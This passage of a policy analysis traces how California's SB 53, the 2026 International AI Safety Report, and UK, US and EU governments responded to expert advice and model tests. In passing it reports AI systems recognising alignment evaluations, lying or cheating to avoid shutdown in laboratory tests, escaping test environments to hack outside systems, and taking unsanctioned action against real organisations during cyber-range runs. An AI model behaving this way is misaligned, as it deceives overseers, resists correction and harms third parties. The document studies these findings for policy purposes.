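The recent case that is easiest to trace is California's. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models by State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked for expert advice on how to regulate them. He chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group reported on 17 June 2025, and on 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill on frontier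 models. Legislators had decided how much of the group's advice to include in it.

### What the veto had ruled out

SB 1047 would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models, required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model killed or injured someone, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

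The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reproduces much of Newsom's veto message. He objected that the vetoed bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it applied strict standards even to their most basic uses. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed that developers needed safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences, and he accepted that California might have to act without the federal government.

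Newsom's message gave the experts guidance publicly, whereas the council's letter to Lighthill did so privately. After the message, nobody could expect Newsom to welcome a new state board or a ban on releasing certain models. Neither measure appeared in the experts' recommendations or in SB 53.

Someone forecasting the law's details from the veto message alone, though, would probably have got two of them wrong. SB 53 singles out developers by the amount of computing they use, much as SB 1047 did. It also leaves out audits, although the passages of the message that the committee reprinted contain no objection to them.

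### Eight principles and the reasons for them

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, endorsed no particular bill. They offered eight principles, which they described as "a package":

1. Targeted rules should balance AI's benefits against its material risks.
2. Policymakers should use many kinds of evidence, including history, modelling and simulation, and not only harms that have already happened.
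3. Early design choices matter because they are hard to reverse.
4. Good rules can protect consumers while drawing on companies' expertise and recognising those with the best safety practices.
5. Companies should disclose more, as part of a "trust but verify" approach.
6. Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing are the main instruments for achieving this.
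7. Governments should collect reports of harmful incidents after models are in use.
8. Thresholds that decide who must obey a rule should fit its purpose, and governments should be able to change them.

The report's case for disclosure rested partly on an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The developers averaged 34 per cent on training data, 31 per cent on how they reduced risks and 15 per cent on how people used their models. The report also cited tobacco and energy companies, whose own research had revealed dangers that they then played down in public, but noted that AI companies might have different motives.

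The authors did not think disclosure was enough. They wrote that because the technology was so new and spreading so quickly, "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", and that outside assessment was "essential". Outsiders were more numerous and more varied than any company's staff, and had no commercial ties to the company. But under their terms of service, many companies could ban researchers who tested for dangers without permission. The authors therefore proposed a safe harbour, a legal protection for researchers acting in the public interest, like the one that computer security testers have.

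Their other reasons were practical. An employee may know that a company is about to release a model in breach of its own safety policy. That could be dangerous without being illegal, so whistleblower laws that cover only lawbreaking would not protect that employee. They favoured requiring developers to report incidents and letting users do so voluntarily, starting with a narrow definition of an incident so that officials could pick out the serious cases.

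The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised against basing thresholds on training computation alone, because computation is a weak guide to risk. It also cautioned against generic measures of company size, because small firms can build powerful models, as DeepSeek in China had shown. But it accepted that a revenue threshold could suit a rule meant to shield start-ups.

### From the July bill to the September bill

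SB 53 predates the experts' report. Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. In July its official title still mentioned only foundation models, whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing centre. SB 1047 had also contained CalCompute and whistleblower protections, so neither idea came from the experts. On 8 July, three weeks after their report, Wiener amended the bill to add duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

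The committee made further changes at its July hearing. Its second staff analysis, *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), for 11 September, lists what legislators then cut "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the two versions.

| Provision | July bill, with the committee's amendments | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
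| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and over $100 million in yearly revenue | Basic duties above 10²⁶ calculations, full duties only with over $500 million in revenue |
| Changes to that definition | Attorney General can make them by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends the state a confidential summary |
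| Outside testers | Developer publishes how much access they had, whether they were independent and any limits on what they could disclose | Developer publishes how far they were involved |
| Theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work | Always a reportable incident | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees who work on safety risks |
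| Highest fine | $10 million for a repeat offence | $1 million |

Most of these changes weakened the bill, but two strengthened it. Developers below the revenue threshold now had some duties, such as reporting incidents. Large developers also had to comply with their published safety frameworks, whereas the July bill had only required them to write, implement and publish them. But the highest fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

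The committee's list of cuts had no separate entry for the change to the outside tester provision. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for the details in the July bill because a reader cannot judge an outside test without knowing how long the testers had and who paid them. Under the September wording, a company can report that outsiders were involved and disclose little else about them.

Legislators also softened the findings at the start of the bill, several of which they had copied almost word for word from the experts' principles. The text that became law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency, but leaves out third-party evaluations, which Bommasani and colleagues had named in the same sentence. The evaluations were already missing by July, and the committee did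 not restore them to the findings when it added audits. The July bill also referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, which had become "concern" by September.

### How the audits came and went

Wiener's text of 8 July did not require audits. The committee's staff pointed out that it therefore did not address a key element of the experts' report, and that SB 1047 and a New York bill, the RAISE Act, had both required them. They compared a company that assesses itself to students grading their own exams. They also argued that waiting for a catastrophe would benefit only bad actors, and that requiring audits could help create a market for auditors.

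The main counterargument came from commenters on the experts' March draft, who said that few organisations were ready to evaluate AI models, that the field had no agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models. The July analysis acknowledged this and proposed a four-year wait. From 2030, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge that. Wiener agreed, and the committee passed the bill 10–0.

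The committee may have wanted audits regardless of what the experts said. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had written two other bills on AI auditing, AB 1018 and AB 1405, and the report gave the committee a good argument for a policy she already supported.

The duty was removed after the July hearing, probably in the final amendments of 5 September, since the September analysis attributes the cut to "recent amendments". It could also have been removed on 29 August, when another committee approved the bill, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 on 12 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

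It is harder to establish who had the audits removed. Staff attributed the cuts as a whole to opposition concerns, without naming an objector for each. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups wrote to the committee in July about a version that did not yet include audits, and in September about one that no longer did. They did not mention audits in either letter. Legislators may also have feared a second veto, but staff did not give that reason.

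The audit would also have differed somewhat from what Bommasani and colleagues had in mind. They distinguished third parties from contractors working for the developer, but the July bill had each developer hire its own auditor. The auditor would have checked whether the company kept its promises, whereas the experts mainly wanted independent people to look for dangers in the models. Neither version of the bill included the experts' proposed safe harbour, which would have helped those people directly.

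### Principle by principle

According to a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law adopted key elements of the report and would take effect on 1 January 2026. The table splits the principles into parts that a legislature could accept or reject separately. The codes apply to SB 53 as of December 2026, and another California law could change them.

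| Proposal | In the report | July bill | Law | In force by late 2026 | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance benefits and risks, use broad evidence, act early, align incentives | Yes | Two repeated in the findings | Two repeated in the findings | No duty attached | Not coded |
| Publish safety and security practices | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, in less detail | Yes | Acted on |
| Publish how people use models | Yes | No | No | No | Dropped |
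| Outside assessment of models | Yes | Audits from 2030 | Companies describe their use of outsiders | Disclosure only | Acknowledged only |
| Safe harbour for outside researchers | Yes | No | No | No | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection that goes beyond lawbreaking | Yes | Yes, with contractors | Yes, without contractors | Yes | Acted on |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for others | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a narrower definition | Yes | Acted on |
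| Thresholds based on more than computation, and not on generic company size | Yes | Computation and revenue | Computation and revenue | Yes | Acted on in part |
| A way to update thresholds and replace the measures | Yes | Attorney General's regulations | Yearly advice to the legislature | First advice due by 1 January 2027 | Acted on in part |
| CalCompute | No | Yes, if funded | Yes, if funded | Unclear | Not coded |

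The first four principles are too general to code. A sponsor could claim that almost any law balances benefits against risks, and could quote that principle without changing any duty in the bill.

The most debatable code is "acknowledged only" for outside assessment. That label fits better than "partial action" because the law requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties, and a company that used none could probably comply by saying so. Another coder might still call the requirement partial action.

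Whistleblower protection keeps the top code even though contractors are no longer covered, because Bommasani and colleagues had left open whether to include them. They said wider coverage would improve accountability but cost more. The loss still matters because, according to the September analysis, outside testers and auditors would no longer be protected. The narrower definition of an incident also fits the advice to begin with a tightly defined set of harms.

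Incident reporting is the best evidence that the report influenced the law. Developers must report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public may also file reports. The experts had recommended this mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. The office already existed, which fits the pattern in earlier cases, whereas audits would have needed a profession that barely existed.

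Companies' compliance is still hard to judge because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the office does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027.

### CalCompute and the missing money

CalCompute would give researchers computing power that universities cannot afford, so that people outside the large companies could study advanced AI and its safety. Bommasani and colleagues noted that several commenters on their draft wanted public money for AI research and better access to computing, but they treated the subject as outside their scope and did not recommend CalCompute.

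The law sets up a consortium of 14 unpaid members to write a plan for the centre by 1 January 2027, but does not build the centre itself. The plan is to cover the likely cost, possible sources of money and who could use the machines. It should place CalCompute within the University of California if possible, and the university could then accept private donations for it.

Even this planning stage depends on funding. According to the code published by Counsel Stack, the CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature pays for it, and it is unclear whether California has done so. Without funding, the consortium has no duty to meet or report, and the deadline does not apply. Funding would pay only for a plan, and the computers would need a further decision. Supporters can truthfully say that CalCompute became law in 2025 even if the state never funds it, just as Congress can authorise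 a programme and never pay for it.

### Selective reading or ordinary compromise

Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. In a July letter, the Secure AI Project and its allies called the report the foundation of the bill and listed four recommendations that the bill carried out: published safety protocols, published test results, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They also stressed that the bill would demand little beyond what companies already did voluntarily. Their list did not include mandatory outside assessment, although the committee was adding audits that month.

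Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the September version and wrote that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure requirements. Bommasani and colleagues had written that transparency alone was insufficient and that companies' claims needed independent checking, which Anthropic's reading left out. The committee's staff were more careful, writing in July that the bill incorporated "major provisions" of the report and changing this by September to "some" of its recommendations.

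Business groups also used the report to support their position. The Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued in September that a revenue threshold went against the experts' warning about company size. They had a point, because when the committee added revenue in July, it cited the advice against relying on computation alone but did not mention the warning about company size. But the groups left out the passage allowing revenue thresholds that protect start-ups, and protecting start-ups was the committee's stated aim.

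The groups had a weaker case when they cited the report against the confidential summaries that large developers must send to the state. The passage they quoted is about publishing details of specific vulnerabilities. Elsewhere the authors wrote that companies could share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government kept it secure.

The law meets the definition of selective reading. The report's authors gave outside assessment its own chapter section and a place in the summary, and they drew the same lesson from the history of the energy industry. They gave it at least as much weight as whistleblower protection, which became law. Because they called their principles a package, legislators could not assume that disclosure was meant to work without independent checks.

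Compromise explains some of this. Legislators understood the case for audits and wrote them into the bill, but gave them up in negotiations before it passed comfortably. They may have reasonably judged that a law without audits was better than another veto or a defeat. The audit requirement was also easy to give up because it would not have taken effect before 2030.

The omission of the safe harbour is harder to explain as a bargain. Neither committee analysis mentions anyone proposing it, opposing it or giving it up, and it would probably have cost the state very little. The committee quoted the experts' case for outside evaluation at length, but stopped just before the part about protecting researchers and used the argument to support audits. The next scheduled review of the law is unlikely to reopen either question, because the Department of Technology has to advise only on which models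 and developers the law should cover.

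## What governments did with the International AI Safety Report and model tests

California's legislators worked from one report and one bill. In 2026, national governments received both the second International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of evidence published on 3 February, and the results of model tests, including those by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### A report with 29 countries behind it

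The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, asked for the report series. A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition from evidence published before December 2025. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A later draft went to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

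Bengio and colleagues report that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to the panel. The list includes China, India and Britain but not the United States. Bengio confirmed in February that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named, gave no reason. Officials may have disliked the content, or they may have been leaving international agreements in general, as they had in January with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Supporting the report committed a government to very little, since the report carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily represent its supporters' views.

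The International AI Safety Report made no recommendations. Bengio and colleagues explained only that they aimed to synthesise evidence, but the panel's membership suggests another reason. Advisers nominated by China, Saudi Arabia and Britain could agree that criminals use AI to attack computer systems without agreeing on what the law should do about it. Because the report made no recommendations, nobody had to reply to it, whereas British ministers answered each of Clifford's 50 recommendations.

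The International AI Safety Report stated firmly that criminals and groups linked to governments were already using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that an AI agent in one competition had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the report added that AI was not yet carrying out attacks fully autonomously. The report was more tentative about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It said that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, though they were improving in some of them, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

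These differences in wording affect what counts as selective reading. Loss of control fills eight pages of the report and cyberattacks seven, but the tentative wording on loss of control gives it less weight. The warning that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use was as firm as the finding on cyberattacks. It has its own entry in the list of key developments at the front, right after the one on cyberattacks, and it appears again in the executive summary. A government that acts on cyberattacks and ignores the problem with tests has therefore read selectively, while one that ignores loss of control may only have followed the level of confidence expressed in the report.

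### What reached the Delhi summit

The report came out two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the latest in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Two ministers wrote forewords. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity and named no specific risk. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, followed the report more closely. He mentioned model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its model reaches a threshold. Neither minister mentioned loss of control or models that recognise when they are being tested.

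The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) also left out Vaishnaw's points. Its signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks", but did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or the report. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Of the 29 countries that had nominated an adviser to the report, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the declaration. So did the United States, which had refused to back the report.

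Negotiators had settled the wording before the ministers arrived. A draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contains the final paragraph on security. The report had come out only a week earlier, which may partly excuse the negotiators, but governments with a nominee on the panel already had access to its findings through drafts.

The governments' priorities are a better explanation. A UN dialogue on AI held in July drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Six of the seven themes in the Delhi declaration concern wider access, skills, science, growth or efficient use of energy,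 which matches what governments later told the UN they wanted.

In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published at the report's launch, Bengio did not predict treaties but hoped for informal coordination. There was some sign of this in the commitments AI companies made at Delhi, separately from the declaration. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that the first commitment concerned data on how people use AI in practice. Such data would help address a complaint by Bengio and colleagues that test performance does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the summit that a new UN panel of scientists aimed to make human control of AI "a technical reality", according to SpaceDaily.

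National governments also summarised the report for their own citizens. The Australian government's web page on it gives one example for each kind of risk: cyberattacks for malicious use, misleading information for malfunctions and the labour market for effects on society. It leaves out loss of control, which the report also lists under malfunctions. The page keeps all three of the report's possible paths for AI progress up to 2030.

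### Britain's research money

The finding on loss of control had more effect in Britain, through AISI's research budget. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million from public and private sources for research on keeping AI systems acting as people intend. During the Delhi summit the British government announced that the fund had grown to about £27 million, with new contributions from OpenAI and Microsoft, and that 60 projects would receive the first grants.

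The fund is the best evidence that governments pay for more than defence against cyberattacks. It is weaker evidence that the 2026 report influenced anyone, because AISI set up the fund six months before the report came out, and officials must already have been negotiating the extra money by then. The first edition, published in January 2025, is a more plausible influence, but Clifford also asked ministers that month to expand the institute's work on foundational safety.

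AISI also studies the problem with tests. In December 2026 it reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases. The institute presumably paid for this work from money ministers had already committed. Because a response must include something new to count, Britain is coded "acknowledged only", although a publicly funded body is clearly taking the finding seriously.

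### The UN panel repeats the findings

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members published their first assessment in July 2026. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking and that models may recognize when they are being tested. It also covered discrimination, children's rights and the environment, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report had left to other bodies.

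The two reports share contributors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chaired the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir had been senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The agreement also does not show that governments had accepted the findings, because UN panel members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives.

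The co-chairs also declined to make recommendations, arguing, according to Tanner and colleagues, that these would politicise the panel's work. But the text says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take account of AI agents, which act with little supervision. A minister could reasonably treat either statement as advice.

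In its executive summary, the panel wrote that AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings". A later passage described deception as increasingly common in practice and cited as evidence models that lied and cheated to avoid shutdown, without mentioning laboratories. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw also left out the laboratory setting when it reported at the start of its article that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. Readers might think this had happened in ordinary use.

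The two reports did, however, give officials a shared vocabulary. At a private meeting in July that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants said that Chinese AI law uses the international safety reports' three categories: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. They also traced California's incident reporting partly to the international report. They must have meant the 2025 edition, because California passed its law months before the second edition came out. The remarks are anonymous and hard to check, but they describe conceptual use of the reports.

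### A simulated network and its three conditions

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model starts with some access and must find its own way to a target. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reported that the model finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The institute warned that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* repeated the warning.

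Experts spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. They worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, and did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At least for a simulated network, these results made the February report out of date in its finding that AI was not yet carrying out attacks with full autonomy.

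Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would get the same result about one time in twenty. All the attempts were also on the same network, so they give little idea of how often the model would succeed on others.

Three conditions further limit the result. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block requests for help with hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which probably made the task easier. The safeguards matter most for members of the public who use the model through OpenAI, because someone who stole the model could avoid them. Defenders would matter to any attacker.

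The table shows which of these conditions appear in the most prominent parts of five texts, the parts a busy official is most likely to read.

| Text | Safeguards off | No defenders | Extra access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), abstract | Yes | No | No |
| Constantin, headline | No | No | No |
| Constantin, summary line | Yes | No | No |
| Faisal, headline and opening paragraphs | No | No | No |
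| EconoTimes, headline and subheading | No | No | No |
| Thesis9, opening paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AISI's abstract gave only one of the three conditions, and the summary line of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gave the same one. The most prominent lines of Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gave none. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an explainer published three days after the test results, gave all three in its first paragraph. The two headlines that mention five hours also use the fastest of the 12 runs as if it were typical.

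This sample is too small to measure how often journalists drop conditions, but it shows that a condition missing from the abstract was less likely to reach a headline or summary. Authors can help prevent this, as the experiments on officials also suggested.

The NCSC responded within about a day. Constantin reported that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice would be sound even if a reader remembered every condition, because many organisations do not watch their networks closely, and OpenAI's safeguards do not protect against attackers who use a different model.

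### Tasks that a model completes half the time

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

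A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at about half of the tasks of that length, so someone has to check the work. If a project needs three such tasks and the failures are unrelated, the model has a one in eight chance of completing all three. Bengio and colleagues used a stricter standard when they wrote that agents could "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks, and a stricter standard always gives a shorter horizon.

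Governments had had little time to respond to METR's November figures by early December, but the UN panel's summary had already cited an older version, a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can accomplish was doubling every four to seven months. Neither the summary nor the caption under the panel's chart of METR's data mentions that the figures are for a 50 per cent success rate. Tanner and colleagues shortened the claim further, to the systems' "software task capacity". The range also covers widely different growth rates. Doubling every seven months multiplies the task length by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. METR's latest rate multiplies it by about 10.

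### Washington acts without the report

The United States took the strongest action of 2026, four months after it refused to back the report. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Tanner and colleagues describe. It creates a classified process for designating the most capable models and a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. It also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences.

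Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, which had launched on 9 June. Both models returned on 1 July. Lawfare recounts the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), which argues that the voluntary framework had become a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

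The evidence behind the withdrawal is unclear. Tanner and colleagues mention the hold on Fable 5 but give no official reason for it. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Hacking is the most likely concern, because Anthropic had restricted a model of the same class in April for that reason, and the order gives leading roles to the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Without a stated reason, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to a test, secret intelligence or a disagreement with the company.

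The order does not directly mention testing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is deciding which models it covers, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has only a consultative role. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test models from five leading companies before release, but it was not clear whether the new framework would use those agreements.

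The centre's position then became weaker. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government's AI safety centre, apparently the same body under a longer name, had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) appeared a day later. The White House may have wanted closer access to the centre's findings. Officials could also use the arrangement to signal which findings they would welcome, as the Science Research Council did with Lighthill.

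Public speeches would have been a poor guide to any of this, including the forced withdrawal. On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). In October Treasury Secretary Bessent criticised alarmism but accepted that safe development was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

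### Brussels responds to escapes from tests

The EU's main response in 2026 concerned AI agents that escaped their tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, the European Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contained and tested their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

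*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) also shows how much test conditions matter. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

AISI had a similar problem in July, when it ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges. AISI explained that in this case it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters. In ten of the runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that the institute had asked readers to treat the result with "caution and nuance",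 and that neither model involved was on sale in the form tested.

Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Lawyers disagree about whether an exemption for research covers these tests. The EU was also loosening other parts of the Act and had postponed its duties on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, so the Commission's new powers don't show that the EU had become stricter in general.

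### Cyberattacks compared with control and testing

The table gives the codes as of 5 December 2026.

| Finding | Government | What followed | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can use AI to break into computer systems | United States | Early access to models and a cybersecurity clearinghouse | Acted on |
| Same finding | Britain, after the December test | Advice to organisations | Acknowledged only |
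| Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use | United States | No known decision | Not coded |
| Same finding | Britain | AISI studies it, probably with money committed earlier | Acknowledged only |
| People could lose control of AI systems | Countries that endorsed the Delhi declaration | No mention in the declaration | Dropped |
| Same finding | Britain | Alignment Project grew to £27 million | Acted on in part |
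| Agents can take harmful action outside a test | EU | Questions to two companies, with investigations planned | Acknowledged only |

The code for Delhi covers only the joint text, because countries such as Britain did more on their own. The code for the EU will change if the Commission opens its investigations and assigns staff to them. The table has no row for the withdrawal of Anthropic's models because officials' reasons are not public.

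Findings on cyberattacks drew the most forceful action, partly because the evidence was stronger. Bengio and colleagues described attacks that were already happening, but thought current systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Several American agencies already had powers over computer security and exports. A test result also identifies one model, which an official can order a company to withdraw, while a 220-page synthesis gives officials no specific model to act on.

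Control did get some money and attention. Britain funded research on it, and the EU turned to it after companies reported real incidents. In both cases, a suitable office or legal power already existed. But the amounts were modest. The whole Alignment Project, including private contributions, comes to about a ninth of the £240 million that the Treasury gave AISI.

The finding on tests is harder to explain in these terms. It was firmly worded, and both Britain and the United States had offices that could work on it. One possible explanation is that it casts doubt on the tests officials were relying on. Thirty days' early access is useful if a model behaves the same way in government tests as it will in public. If the model recognises the tests, the same access could reassure officials about abilities or behaviour they have not seen. Acting on the finding would mean paying for better tests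 and trusting the existing ones less, which is awkward for a government to announce just after it has built a policy on access.

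## Forecasting which conclusions a funder will act on

After a government ignores a warning, observers can usually find a reason. A forecaster has to weigh the possible reasons beforehand, using only public information, and give a probability that others can check later.

### The procedure

1. Choose one conclusion, one funder and one deadline.
2. Write down what would count as action, and where the evidence would appear.
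3. Start from a base rate.
4. Adjust it for six things: whether the funder wanted the conclusion, whether a decision is pending, what the action costs, who bears that cost, whether an office exists to do the work, and how specific the conclusion is.
5. Record the probability, the date and the reasons, and do not change them afterwards. New information calls for a new entry.

Nobody can mark a forecast wrong if it has no deadline. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and two years later he ordered new safety rules that revived parts of it, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A 2024 forecast that California would reject those ideas would be right or wrong depending on the year someone checked it.

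Deciding what counts as acting on a conclusion takes care. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that included independent audits (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). In December the White House published dates for these commitments. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Even if all six companies have auditors in place on 1 January, the outcome codes would not count the federal government as having acted on the advice to require outside audits, because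 it has made no rule and committed no money. A forecaster needs to settle this definition before January, when both sides will have a reason to dispute it.

The evidence needed to resolve a forecast also has to be public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed its framework for testing advanced models. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had not released the text, so nobody outside the government could resolve a forecast about what the framework requires.

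When the conclusion is a finding, the forecaster must also name the commitment that would be a sensible response to it. Forecasters will name different commitments, so forecasts about findings are less reliable than forecasts about recommendations.

### Six adjustments

The base rate for AI advice was 20 to 50 per cent within two years. The forecasts below start from 30 per cent, in the lower half of that range, because their deadlines are only about a year away.

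Adjustments work better on odds than on probabilities. Doubling a probability of 60 per cent gives 120 per cent, which is impossible. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A probability of 60 per cent is odds of 1.5. Doubling gives odds of 3, or 75 per cent.

| Question | Raise the odds if | Lower the odds if |
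|---|---|---|
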